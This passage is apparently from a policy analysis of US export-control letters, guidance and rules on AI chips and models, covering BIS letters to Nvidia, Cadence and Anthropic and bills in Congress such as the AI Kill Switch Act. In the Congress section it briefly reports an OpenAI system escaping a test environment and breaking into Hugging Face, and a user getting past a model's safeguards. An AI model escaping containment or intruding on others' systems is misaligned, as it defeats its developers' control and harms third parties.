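The law professor Lars Noah criticised this way of governing in *Administrative Arm-Twisting in the Shadow of Congressional Delegations of Authority* (1997). He used "arm-twisting" to mean an agency's threat to impose a penalty or withhold a benefit unless a company agrees to something the agency could not directly require. Companies that depend on the agency's approval tend to give in, so courts never consider whether the agency had the power, and the limits Congress set go unenforced.

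Tim Wu, another law professor, defended some informal pressure in *Agency Threats* (2011). He argued that when an industry is changing quickly, an agency may get the facts wrong and be stuck with a bad rule, or wait and leave a real danger unaddressed. A threat lets it act at once and change its mind later. Wu thought threats were much harder to justify in mature industries, where an agency knows enough to write a rule.

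Frontier AI in June 2026 fits Wu's description well. Officials were dealing with new hacking abilities, had no agreed test for them and needed only a short pause from OpenAI. A formal rule could hardly have been ready in time, and it might have set a standard that the next model made obsolete.

Noah's objection still applies to the part of the arrangement that affected Americans. Export law might have let the Commerce Department restrict GPT-5.6 abroad, but the government has not identified any statute that let it choose which American companies could use the model first. If officials used the fear of export controls to get agreement to that choice, they used it to get something they had no authority to order.

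Wu's argument also weakens as a temporary arrangement becomes routine. Officials were still clearing partners for early access in mid-September, more than six weeks after finishing the framework. By then they knew enough to put their terms into seven pages and go through them with the largest companies, so it is hard to argue that the field was moving too fast for written rules.

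## Can firms plan around letters and guidance?

Firms can prepare for the possibility of a letter, but they usually can't tell when one will come, what it will cover or when it will end. Most of the known letters since 2021 led to a withdrawal, a deal or a published measure, which took between 18 days and about eight months. Published guidance is easier to plan around because every company can read the same text. But the guidance BIS issued in May 2026 to settle a question about chip exports left some of its terms undefined. The constitutional rule on fair notice helps little because it protects companies from surprise penalties, not surprise restrictions.

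### Four parts of predictability

A company can plan around a control if it can do four things:

- find out what the rule is before it acts
- tell whether the rule covers its product and its customers
- estimate how long the rule will last
- expect the government to treat its rivals the same way.

Suppose a developer spends a year building a model to sell worldwide. If it knows early that models with certain hacking abilities need an export licence, it can apply in time or start with American customers only. But it has to guess if it can't tell whether its model has those abilities as the rule defines them. The length of a restriction matters because a company can wait out two weeks but may have to lay off staff or redesign the product if it expects two years. Equal treatment matters because customers who lose one supplier will turn to another and may stay there.

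### Letters about chips and design software

BIS keeps its letters private, so most of what is known about them comes from publicly traded companies, which must tell investors about large losses. One early letter became public through a criminal case against Cadence, an American maker of chip design software. According to a Justice Department court document, BIS told Cadence on 2 November 2021 that one Chinese customer posed an unacceptable risk of acting as a front for the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese institution on the public Entity List. BIS added the customer to that list the following June.

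The letters became much better known in 2022. On 24 August Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, gave investors a sales forecast. Two days later the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to send its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia. Converge Digest reported that the forecast included about $400 million in Chinese sales that the requirement might affect, and that the requirement also covered future Nvidia chips above certain performance thresholds. *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (McGregor, 2022) described similar limits on AMD, Nvidia's main rival. On 7 October BIS issued an industry-wide rule on advanced chips and chipmaking, which Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) called "long-awaited".

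BIS tightened the rule a year later and gave companies 30 days to prepare. It then told Nvidia that the new licence requirements applied to the company immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily (2023). Nvidia expected little short-term effect because demand in other countries was strong.

In October 2024 TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, told the Commerce Department that one of its chips had turned up in an AI processor made by Huawei, which the United States had blacklisted. Within weeks the department sent TSMC a letter (WorldECR, *US orders TSMC to stop shipping advanced chips to Chinese clients*, 2024) restricting advanced chips for AI systems in China from 11 November (The Hindu, 2024). In January 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule with new licence and reporting requirements for chip manufacturers generally (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export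 Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026).

The most expensive letter on record concerned Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that the company had designed to comply with US restrictions (Fortune, 2025). On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered any other Nvidia chip that exchanged data with its memory or with other chips as fast as the H20 did. Five days later officials said the requirement would last for "the indefinite future", according to a filing in which Nvidia (2025) estimated the resulting charge at up to $5.5 billion. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the Commerce Department had also restricted AMD's MI308 chip.

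The charge was $4.5 billion, for excess stock and orders Nvidia had already placed with suppliers. In its quarterly results, Nvidia (2025) also reported that it couldn't ship another $2.5 billion of H20 products and expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the next quarter. The three figures can't simply be added together, because the first is a cost and the other two are lost sales.

In August 2025 the administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell some chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15% of the proceeds. Later that month Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had not published a regulation setting out this arrangement, and the company left its H20 chip out of its forecast, according to Fortune (2025). In January 2026 the government published a rule that eased licensing for some advanced chips. The rule, in the Federal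 Register (2026), requires applicants to show, among other things, that exports would not delay orders from American customers.

The letters about chip-design software lasted a much shorter time. On 23 May 2025 BIS told Cadence that it needed a licence to supply certain design software whenever a party to the transaction was in China. Siemens received a letter the same day, and Synopsys on 29 May. Synopsys (2025) suspended its financial forecasts for the quarter and the year. Its shares had fallen more than 10% over two days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Suspends Guidance After US Notice on Export Curbs* (2025).

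BIS withdrew the restrictions on Cadence and Synopsys on 2 July. Synopsys (2025) said that day that it was still assessing the financial impact. Hemmelgarn (2025) announced on 3 July that Siemens had resumed sales and support in China.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department sent letters telling at least a handful of chipmaking equipment suppliers to stop certain shipments to two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. An unnamed source told Reuters that suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales (*US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*, carried by The Standard). Shares in the three largest American toolmakers fell between 3.1% and 5.8% in a day.

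| Recipient and date | What needed a licence | Reported cost | What followed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence, 2 November 2021 | Sales to one Chinese customer | None reported | Public listing of the customer, 28 June 2022 | 238 |
| Nvidia, 26 August 2022 | A100, H100 and comparable chips for China and Russia | About $400 million of forecast sales at risk | Industry-wide rule, 7 October 2022 | 42 |
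| Nvidia, 23 October 2023 | Chips under a new rule, ahead of its start date | Little expected | Rule took effect for everyone, 17 November 2023 | 25 |
| TSMC, from 11 November 2024 | Advanced AI chips for China | None reported | Rule for chip manufacturers, 16 January 2025 | 66 |
| Nvidia, 9 April 2025 | H20 and comparable chips for China and other embargoed countries | $4.5 billion charge, plus lost sales | 15% plan in August 2025; rule easing some chip licences, 15 January 2026 | 281 to the rule |
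| Cadence, 23 May 2025 | Chip-design software for China | No dollar figure | Withdrawal, 2 July 2025 | 40 |
| Synopsys, 29 May 2025 | Chip-design software for China | Forecasts suspended | Withdrawal, 2 July 2025 | 34 |
| Toolmakers, April 2026 | Equipment for two Hua Hong plants | Possibly billions in sales | No replacement reported | – |
| Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | Two AI models for all foreign persons | No figure published | Withdrawal after company commitments, 30 June 2026 | 18 |

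### What the record shows

Every letter in the table from before 2025 preceded a public measure. A company that received one in 2022 could treat it as an early version of a rule its competitors would soon have to follow. That assumption has been much less safe since April 2025. The administration withdrew the software letters, offered to license the H20 for a share of the revenue, and lifted the controls on Anthropic after the company made promises about its safeguards. Reuters noted in the Hua Hong report that the Trump administration has used letters fairly often but has not always turned them into regulations.

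Letters also seem to have become more common. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) wrote that BIS "rarely uses" them. A year later Nancy Fischer, a trade lawyer at Pillsbury, said she was seeing "more and more" of them (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says*, 2023). These are practitioners' impressions, since BIS doesn't publish a count.

Nine rows are too few to establish how long a typical letter lasts. Letters that cost a company little, or that go to private companies, may never become public, so the record probably overrepresents expensive ones. Mayer Brown (2022) cited a New York Times source who said that other makers of chip tools and design software received letters that summer. The apparent change in 2025 coincided with a change of president and may reflect how one administration negotiates with China more than how letters usually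 work.

It is just as hard to tell what ended each restriction. In June 2025, Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* connected the software letters to negotiations over China's exports of rare earth minerals and suggested that the administration might retract the letters if relations improved. The administration retracted them within weeks. If trade talks were the reason, Cadence could not have ended the restriction sooner by changing its software or customer checks. Anthropic had more influence over its case because it could train a new filter.

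The letters do worst on the advance knowledge part of the four-part test. Nvidia had read the published limits and designed a chip to fit within them, as a careful company should. Thomas Martin, a portfolio manager, told Fortune that the company still got "a little blindsided". As its experience shows, designing a product close to any published threshold is risky because BIS can use a letter to restrict the product for a feature that the threshold doesn't measure.

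Recipients usually know whether a letter covers them, but even they can find the details unclear. Cadence told investors that it was asking BIS for clarification, and Yicai Global's *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump* reported that Cadence called the new requirements complex.

None of these companies could have estimated from what officials told it how long its restriction would last. The H20 requirement was supposed to last indefinitely, but four months later the President's team was offering to license sales. Anthropic's restriction was to last "until further notice" and ended in less than three weeks.

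A company also can't tell from a licence requirement how many licences it will get. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2022) complained that BIS had refused fewer than 1% of licences for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC over a six-month period, although both were on the Entity List. By August 2025, however, Applied Materials, the largest American supplier of chipmaking equipment, expected lower sales in China partly because so many of its applications were still pending (Export Compliance Daily, *Chip Firm Projects Continued BIS Export Licensing Delays*, 2025). Miller & Chevalier found that BIS was taking longer on average to process applications and had less contact with the public. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) likewise describes a Commerce Department that emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry. Less contact makes it harder for a company to resolve its doubts by asking.

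### How letters treat rivals

A competitor that hasn't received a letter can keep selling a similar product. For six days in May 2025, Cadence and Siemens had letters but Synopsys, which had a larger market share than either in 2021, did not. Caixin Global (2025) reported that on 29 May customers in mainland China could no longer download Cadence's software or a Siemens program, but could still get software from Synopsys. Synopsys received its own letter the same day.

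Fischer said some recipients considered the letters unfair for this reason, and the Semiconductor Industry Association objected to the 2022 letters. Michael McCaul, then the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, requested copies of the Commerce Department's letters and asked why some firms had received them "but not others", according to Export Compliance Daily (2022). He also asked why some firms seemed to have exemptions and grace periods.

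The government can correct unequal treatment by turning a letter to particular firms into a rule that also covers their competitors. *Biden to hit China with broader curbs on U.S. chip and tool*, a September 2022 Reuters story carried by Lincoln Daily News, reported that the coming regulation could cover companies trying to challenge Nvidia and AMD. But a rule removes competitors' advantage only once it takes effect, and several later letters never became rules. The control on Fable 5, for example, ended without an equivalent order to OpenAI.

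Foreign competitors can benefit even after a restriction ends. Yicai Global reported that shares in Chinese design-software makers rose after the May 2025 letters, and Reuters said Hua Hong might be able to replace American tools with Chinese or other foreign ones. A customer that has lost a supplier overnight has reason to keep a second one even after the first returns. Legion and other businesses that built products on Fable 5 could do the same by making their software work with several developers' models. That costs money, but it doesn't require them to predict what BIS will do.

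Developers can also prepare to limit the damage from a letter, even though they can't predict when it will come. For example, a developer that can check its users' nationality could keep serving Americans under an order like the one in June.

### The chip guidance of 31 May 2026

Guidance avoids several of these problems because BIS publishes it for everyone at once. Twelve days before the letter to Anthropic, BIS released *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It dealt with confusion BIS had created a year earlier by announcing that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

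From November 2023, an exporter needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a Shanghai company's data centre in Malaysia, because the company had its headquarters in China. In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule moved that requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters couldn't tell whether the older requirement still applied. BIS said in the guidance that it was still enforcing the older requirement.

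That settled the main question, and the law firm Crowell & Moring concluded that the guidance "closes an ambiguity". Baker McKenzie was less satisfied, because BIS didn't say whether a company can have more than one "ultimate parent company". The requirement applies to any company with such a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, so the answer would matter for a joint venture that a Chinese company and a Malaysian company own equally. Lawyers had wondered about this since 2023, and BIS arguably made the question harder by using the plural "ultimate parent companies" at one point.

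The other gap concerned data centres that already had chips they should not have received. Under the EAR, a company generally may not use or service an item if it knows the item was exported illegally. BIS said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide operators of data centers" to stop using such chips. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, pointed out that BIS did not define "bona fide operators" or give a timeline for further guidance. An operator therefore couldn't be sure that the reassurance covered it, or would still apply when it next signed a multi-year customer contract.

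Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* identified an easily missed change in the license requirement. The 2023 requirement applied only if an exporter knew that the chips were going to a Chinese-owned company. BIS now relied on the Diffusion Rule's provision, which has no such condition. An exporter could therefore break the rule unknowingly if a customer misrepresented its ownership.

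BIS answered one further question in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), updated on 17 June, confirming that the guidance also covered larger products containing the chips. On 19 November it formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also used the same headquarters test for new limits on data centres abroad.

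Unlike any letter, the guidance treated rivals equally and gave them an answer they could all read. Its timing was much worse, because exporters had waited more than a year for the answer and some may have shipped chips in the meantime. BIS ended the document by referring readers to the procedure for reporting their own violations.

### Fair notice

Due process sets a legal minimum called fair notice, which bars the government from punishing a company for breaking a rule that the company had no reasonable way to understand. Anthropic claimed a separate right in its dispute with the Pentagon, the right to respond before the government acts.

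In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the company had used a solvent to clean toxic chemicals called PCBs out of old electrical transformers, then distilled the solvent for reuse. The Environmental Protection Agency read its rules as forbidding the distillation and fined the company $25,000. The D.C. Circuit found this reading permissible but cancelled the fine. It held that a company acting in good faith must be able to identify what an agency expects with "ascertainable certainty" from the regulations and the agency's other public statements.

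The Supreme Court applied the principle to a change of policy in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012). The Federal Communications Commission had found three broadcasts indecent, two for isolated swear words and one for about seven seconds of nudity. The Court set the findings aside because the commission had announced its stricter policy on such brief moments only after the programmes aired, so the broadcasters had no fair notice. The commission had not fined Fox and promised not to hold the finding against it later, but the justices would not make the company rely on an agency's goodwill.

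An informed letter easily passes this test in most cases. In the General Electric case, the D.C. Circuit gave the example of an agency that tells a company it needs a permit for a process. If the company goes ahead without one, the earlier contact counts as notice. A letter from BIS works in almost the same way, and it applies only to later exports. Nvidia couldn't complain of unfair notice about the H20, because nobody tried to punish it for chips it had already sold. Its billions in losses came from stock and orders for a product it could no longer sell freely, and fair notice doesn't protect a company against such losses.

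If Anthropic had kept serving foreign users and the government had sought a penalty, the company might have had a partial defence, because the June letter conflicted with BIS's 2014 opinion on remote use of software. The government would have replied that officials had told Anthropic by telephone to take the models down, so the company knew what they wanted.

Exporters that sent chips to Chinese-owned data centres between May 2025 and May 2026 would have a better argument, because BIS later acknowledged that companies were asking what remained in force. But the licence requirement stayed in the published regulations throughout, where a cautious exporter could have read it.

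Fair notice gives almost no protection to the competitors and customers of a firm that receives a letter. The government can't punish AMD for ignoring a letter addressed to Nvidia, so the Constitution doesn't require BIS to tell AMD about it. A Chinese chip designer using Cadence's software had no right to a warning either. According to Kirkland & Ellis, the 2025 letters didn't affect software already installed in China but stopped updates and patches. A designer halfway through a chip could therefore keep working, but couldn't know when its tools would next be fixed.

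### The case for letters

The main argument for letters is speed. The 2022 letter restricted Nvidia's chips 42 days before BIS had a rule ready, when the company could otherwise have shipped many of them. TSMC's letter came within weeks of the discovery that its chip had reached Huawei. By contrast, BIS took 555 days to formally repeal the Diffusion Rule after announcing that it would. Even a few weeks may be too long to wait when officials learn about a weakness in a model already on sale.

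Letters are less clearly necessary when officials have had time to prepare. ECRA exempts export rules from the usual comment period, and BIS can make a rule effective on the day it appears, as it did in January 2025 and November 2026. A letter therefore mainly saves the time needed to draft a rule and get other departments to agree. Officials also haven't always acted quickly. According to the Justice Department, Cadence last sold to its suspect customer in September 2020, almost 14 months before BIS sent the letter. The April 2025 notice reached Nvidia after it had sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips that quarter, so the restriction was hardly an immediate response to a new product.

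The need for secrecy is a good reason to keep some information out of a public rule. Publishing the details of how to bypass a model's safeguards would help the people BIS wants to stop, and so would revealing intelligence sources.

But restrictions imposed by letter have rarely stayed secret. Synopsys announced its letter the same day, Anthropic announced its own within hours, and Nvidia disclosed the H20 requirement within a week. Unnamed sources told Reuters about the letters concerning TSMC and Hua Hong. The government's evidence stayed private, but BIS could also leave that out of a public notice. Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department publish guidance on the kind of threat it saw in Anthropic's models, the steps that would remove it and the likelihood that other models had similar weaknesses. That would have let other developers check their own products without giving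 attackers a method.

The third advantage is that a letter can have a narrow target. After the letters about Cadence's customer and the two Hua Hong plants, other companies in China could still buy the same products. A general rule might have restricted far more trade to deal with the same risk.

However, narrow letters can leave gaps. Chris McGuire, by then at the Council on Foreign Relations, welcomed the Hua Hong letters but warned that they would have no effect unless they also covered shipments from the toolmakers' foreign subsidiaries. It can also be hard to tell which plants make advanced chips, so a letter that names two plants may omit another that makes them.

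The broader letters are harder to call precise. Kirkland & Ellis said the 2025 software letters were new in treating all of China as a risk, but the 2022 letter to Nvidia had already covered exports of its most powerful chips to anywhere in China or Russia. The letter to Anthropic was narrow only in naming one company and two models.

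## Would a published rule or a new statute last longer?

A published rule does not reliably last longer than a letter. The only published export control aimed at the weights of advanced AI models stayed in the regulations for 22 months, and BIS never enforced it. A statute is harder to undo, but the bills in Congress address different problems. The bill that has passed the House would make a letter like June's easier to defend, but it would not make future letters easier to predict or challenge.

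### The published control on model weights

The control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, officially the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS added an entry to its control list, export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (basic calculations). Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that BIS used computation as a rough measure of a model's ability. The threshold was about twice the computation used to train the most advanced models at the time, so the entry covered no existing model.

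BIS left out open-weight models. It also left out any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open-weight one, so the threshold could rise as open models improved. An open model that a company trained further in private came under the control only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher.

Sending controlled weights to any country required a licence. BIS would presume refusal unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 partners, such as Canada, Japan and Germany. Companies headquartered in those places were exempt if they stored the weights securely and outside embargoed countries. The rule, reprinted in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also covered models trained abroad on controlled American chips.

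If BIS had been enforcing this rule in June 2026 and Fable 5 had been above the threshold, the Toronto programmer, who receives only answers, would have been unaffected. A Canadian engineer on Anthropic's permanent staff in San Francisco could have kept working on the weights, because the rule exempted permanent employees of American companies from the deemed-export requirement. Anthropic could have worked this out 17 months in advance. But the rule would not have stopped foreigners from using the model, which is what officials wanted in June.

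The rule took effect on 13 January 2025. Companies had until 15 May to comply, and the comment period ended the same day. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO later found that the department should have sent this non-enforcement policy to Congress. For the next 18 months, the regulations still contained a control on models that BIS was not enforcing, but they did not include the control that BIS imposed by letter.

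### Whether other published rules last

The Affiliates Rule is a similar case to the Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it on 30 September 2025, extending restrictions on listed companies to firms connected with them. About six weeks later, BIS suspended the rule for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension until 10 January 2027. BIS scheduled that notice for publication on 9 November 2026, the day the first suspension was due to end, so exporters had little notice of whether they would need to resume checking their customers' owners.

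BIS also cancelled an entire Biden-era rule on firearms exports, with immediate effect, on the day it published the Affiliates Rule, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS rescinds previous firearms interim final rule and revises ECCNs for firearms* (2025).

ECRA's exemptions made these rules easy both to make and to reverse. All three began as interim final rules, which an agency can put into effect before it considers public comments. The exemptions also cover suspensions and repeals, so BIS did not have to take comments first or justify the reversals in court. An agency acting outside ECRA would have to explain a reversal, as the State Department found when Judge Lasnik set aside its decision on gun files.

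Some published controls have lasted much longer. The chip restrictions of October 2022 are still in place after a change of president, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a clear long-term trend towards stricter controls, "albeit in fits and starts". Both the Biden and Trump administrations wanted to keep advanced chips from China, but only the Biden administration supported the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing system. Political agreement seems to be a better explanation than publication for how long these controls lasted.

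### The interim final rule of November 2026

The rule that repealed ECCN 4E091 took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department again relied on ECRA to act without prior notice and comment.

Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power that they could not buy. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will give "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS adds up the chips' processing performance and sets the limit at 12 million units, or roughly 760 high-end chips by the conversion Perkins Coie used for the Diffusion Rule. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator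 can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several sites.

The rule also applies when a data centre's customers change after the chips arrive. Operators that were already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", a phrase that leaves the restrictions unspecified. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. It separately required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, so even this part of a published rule can change quickly.

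BIS's summary of the rule lists controls on chips and computing power but no licence requirement for using a hosted model. The law firm Wiley similarly concluded in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows but does not entirely overturn BIS's old position that remote use of hosted software is not an export.

BIS controlled remote computing without redefining "export" by attaching a condition to the shipment of chips across a border. It can't use the same method for a model whose weights stay in Virginia, because there is no shipment. The rule might affect some use of models hosted abroad. If an American developer ran its model on exported chips in Malaysia and sold a Chinese company a very large amount of use, BIS could argue that the developer was giving that company "direct or indirect access" to computing power.

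No entry on the control list now specifically names model weights. Weights that a developer keeps private are still subject to the EAR, so the general restrictions on embargoed countries and military users apply, and BIS can still send informed letters. BIS removed its specific control on models five months after it had restricted two models by letter, so letters are now its most direct way of controlling the next model.

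The rule also raised a new question about who makes export policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A company that consults BIS to anticipate controls may therefore be talking to the wrong officials.

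### What a new rule on models would fix

A published control on models would avoid the weakest parts of the June letter. BIS would not need to call a worldwide restriction a requirement for "specific exports", or find a risk involving foreign military intelligence. It could rely on ECRA's general powers, as it did for the Affiliates Rule suspension, instead of the section on emerging technologies, which requires agencies to have first "identified" the technology. Every developer with a similar model would face the same restriction and could read its terms.

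But BIS could not settle by regulation whether using a model over the internet is an export, because ECRA itself defines "export". If BIS declared that it is, a developer who disagreed would have the same limited routes to court as a company that receives a letter.

A rule could also be easier than a letter to challenge on free speech grounds. A rule that required a licence to post model weights online would invite a challenge to the whole scheme, of the kind the *Bernstein* panel allowed. A rule limited to weights that developers keep secret would be much safer.

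### A temporary place on the control list

BIS already has a procedure that falls between a private letter and a permanent rule. In 2012 it created a temporary category, 0Y521, for items it thinks it should control but that are not yet on the list. A letter for the type of item replaces the "Y", so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521.

The Defense and State departments must agree to a temporary listing and find that the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify the control. BIS then publishes a description of the item, and the control can take effect the same day. The listing expires after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry. BIS can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the government has proposed the control to the relevant group of allied countries. Any further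 extension requires the under secretary to decide that it serves national security or foreign policy.

BIS has used the category for AI software before. In January 2020 it listed software designed to train neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images. The control applied at once to exports to every country except Canada, and BIS took comments afterwards. BIS defined the software by its function, without naming a company, so the control covered competing products too.

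If the department had handled Fable 5 this way, Anthropic's rivals and customers could have read the description, and OpenAI would have known whether its own model was covered. The restriction would also have had an end date, and Kessler could not have said, as he did about the letter, that it needed no review by other departments.

Officials could not have defined the category in an afternoon, however, because they would have had to describe a dangerous level of hacking ability precisely enough for a developer to test for it, and they had no agreed test. They could have sent a short letter first and replaced it with a temporary listing a few weeks later, which would have shortened the period in which only one company was restricted. But a temporary listing, like any other export control, applies only to exports and is exempt from APA review.

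### Four proposals in Congress

The bills differ most in who could stop a model and whether a judge would be involved.

| Proposal | Who could restrict a model | Standard | Notice and time limits | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | BIS | BIS's judgment under ECRA | No new limits reported | No APA review, as for other ECRA controls |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | An imminent or catastrophic-risk event | None reported for shutdown orders | APA review, unless the bill excludes it |
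| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Evaluators report such a risk within 72 hours | A judge decides before the government can block a model |
| FRONTIER Act | No power to block a model reported | Duties that depend on the developer's size | Ongoing assessments and incident reports | None reported |

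The Remote Access Security Act would fix a problem BIS can't fix alone, because the department would no longer have to argue that the Toronto programmer's use of Fable counts as an export. The bill has passed the House but still needs to pass the Senate.

Developers have reason to object that the bill gives them no right to an explanation, a deadline or a hearing. Because the bill works through ECRA, the bar on APA review would also cover the new controls, and BIS could presumably impose them by letter. A company that received such a letter could no longer make its best legal argument against it.

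**The AI Kill Switch Act** responds to a different danger. Reps. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, just after OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. According to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model it had lost control of. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) adds that developers would have to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their models. Nobody appears to have reported a vote on the bill.

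The act would give the government an explicit power to stop a model for everyone, so officials would not have to reach Americans indirectly through a control on foreigners. An order under the act would also fall outside ECRA, and a developer could ask a court to review it under the APA unless Congress provided otherwise. But the act might not have applied to Fable 5, because a user getting past a model's safeguards is different from a model escaping its developer. In that case, the department would still have used export law.

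An opinion article, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, compares the bill's required shutdown mechanism to a government backdoor in 1990s encryption chips, in which researchers found a serious flaw. It argues that attackers could use a shutdown mechanism to disable banks or power grids that depend on AI. This objection is weaker for hosted models, since Anthropic could already switch off Fable 5 and did so within hours. The article's other criticisms are stronger. The bill gives the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, wide discretion over what counts as a frontier risk, and it uses a company's revenue and computing power to measure danger. Its draft wording also exempts incidents during structured testing, so it would not cover the kind of escape that prompted the bill.

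**Anthropic's draft** would give the government the least discretion. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. A federal judge, not an agency, would have the power to halt a model, according to BagheeraAltered's cybersecurity newsletter *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026).

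A statute that set the standard and required the government to prove its case to a judge before a restriction began would fix more of a letter's legal weaknesses than any of the other proposals. These safeguards are close to those *Freedman* requires for censorship schemes, so the procedure would probably survive even if courts decided that a model's answers were speech.

It would also have made the June shutdown much harder to justify. On the public evidence, the bypass exposed flaws that other models could also find, which would probably not amount to an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage. Officials might have had stronger private evidence, but they would have had to show it to a judge. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The objection is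 sound if the standard is too high, because a risk can be serious before anyone can prove it is imminent.

Going to court first doesn't have to take long. In the dispute over gun files, Judge Lasnik issued a restraining order the day after the states sued. The 72-hour reporting period looks less suited to an emergency, since officials went from Amazon's warning to a shutdown in about a day.

Anthropic also has an interest in a law that makes its models hard to block. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would need no licence under Anthropic's draft bill, and that the company promised to rewrite wording on state laws that it admitted was "not precise enough". It defended the rest as "sensible policies". Nobody appears to have introduced the draft in Congress.

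The FRONTIER Act is the main rival to Anthropic's draft, and Hashim considers it much stronger. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House, but there appear to be no reports of a vote there. Lieu's office describes a national standard under which developers would publish information about their models, manage risks, undergo audits and report incidents that could lead to a catastrophe. DW says that what appears to be the same bill would require independent security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department.

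Regular audits could have given officials and Anthropic a shared account of Fable's abilities before its release, which they lacked in June. But the bill bases duties on a developer's size, and a small company can also build a dangerous model. Unless Congress also changes ECRA, the department could still send an informed letter right after receiving a reassuring audit.

### When the government does not enforce a statute

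A statute normally outlasts a rule because repealing a statute takes both houses of Congress and usually the President's signature. But a President can leave a statute unenforced. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law on 17 January 2025. Three days later, Trump told the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days, and he then extended the delay several times.

The law stayed on the books throughout, with large penalties for any company that distributed or hosted TikTok. Apple and Google put the app back in their stores after Attorney General Pam Bondi assured them in private letters that they would not face liability, so they were relying on an official's letters even though a statute bound them.
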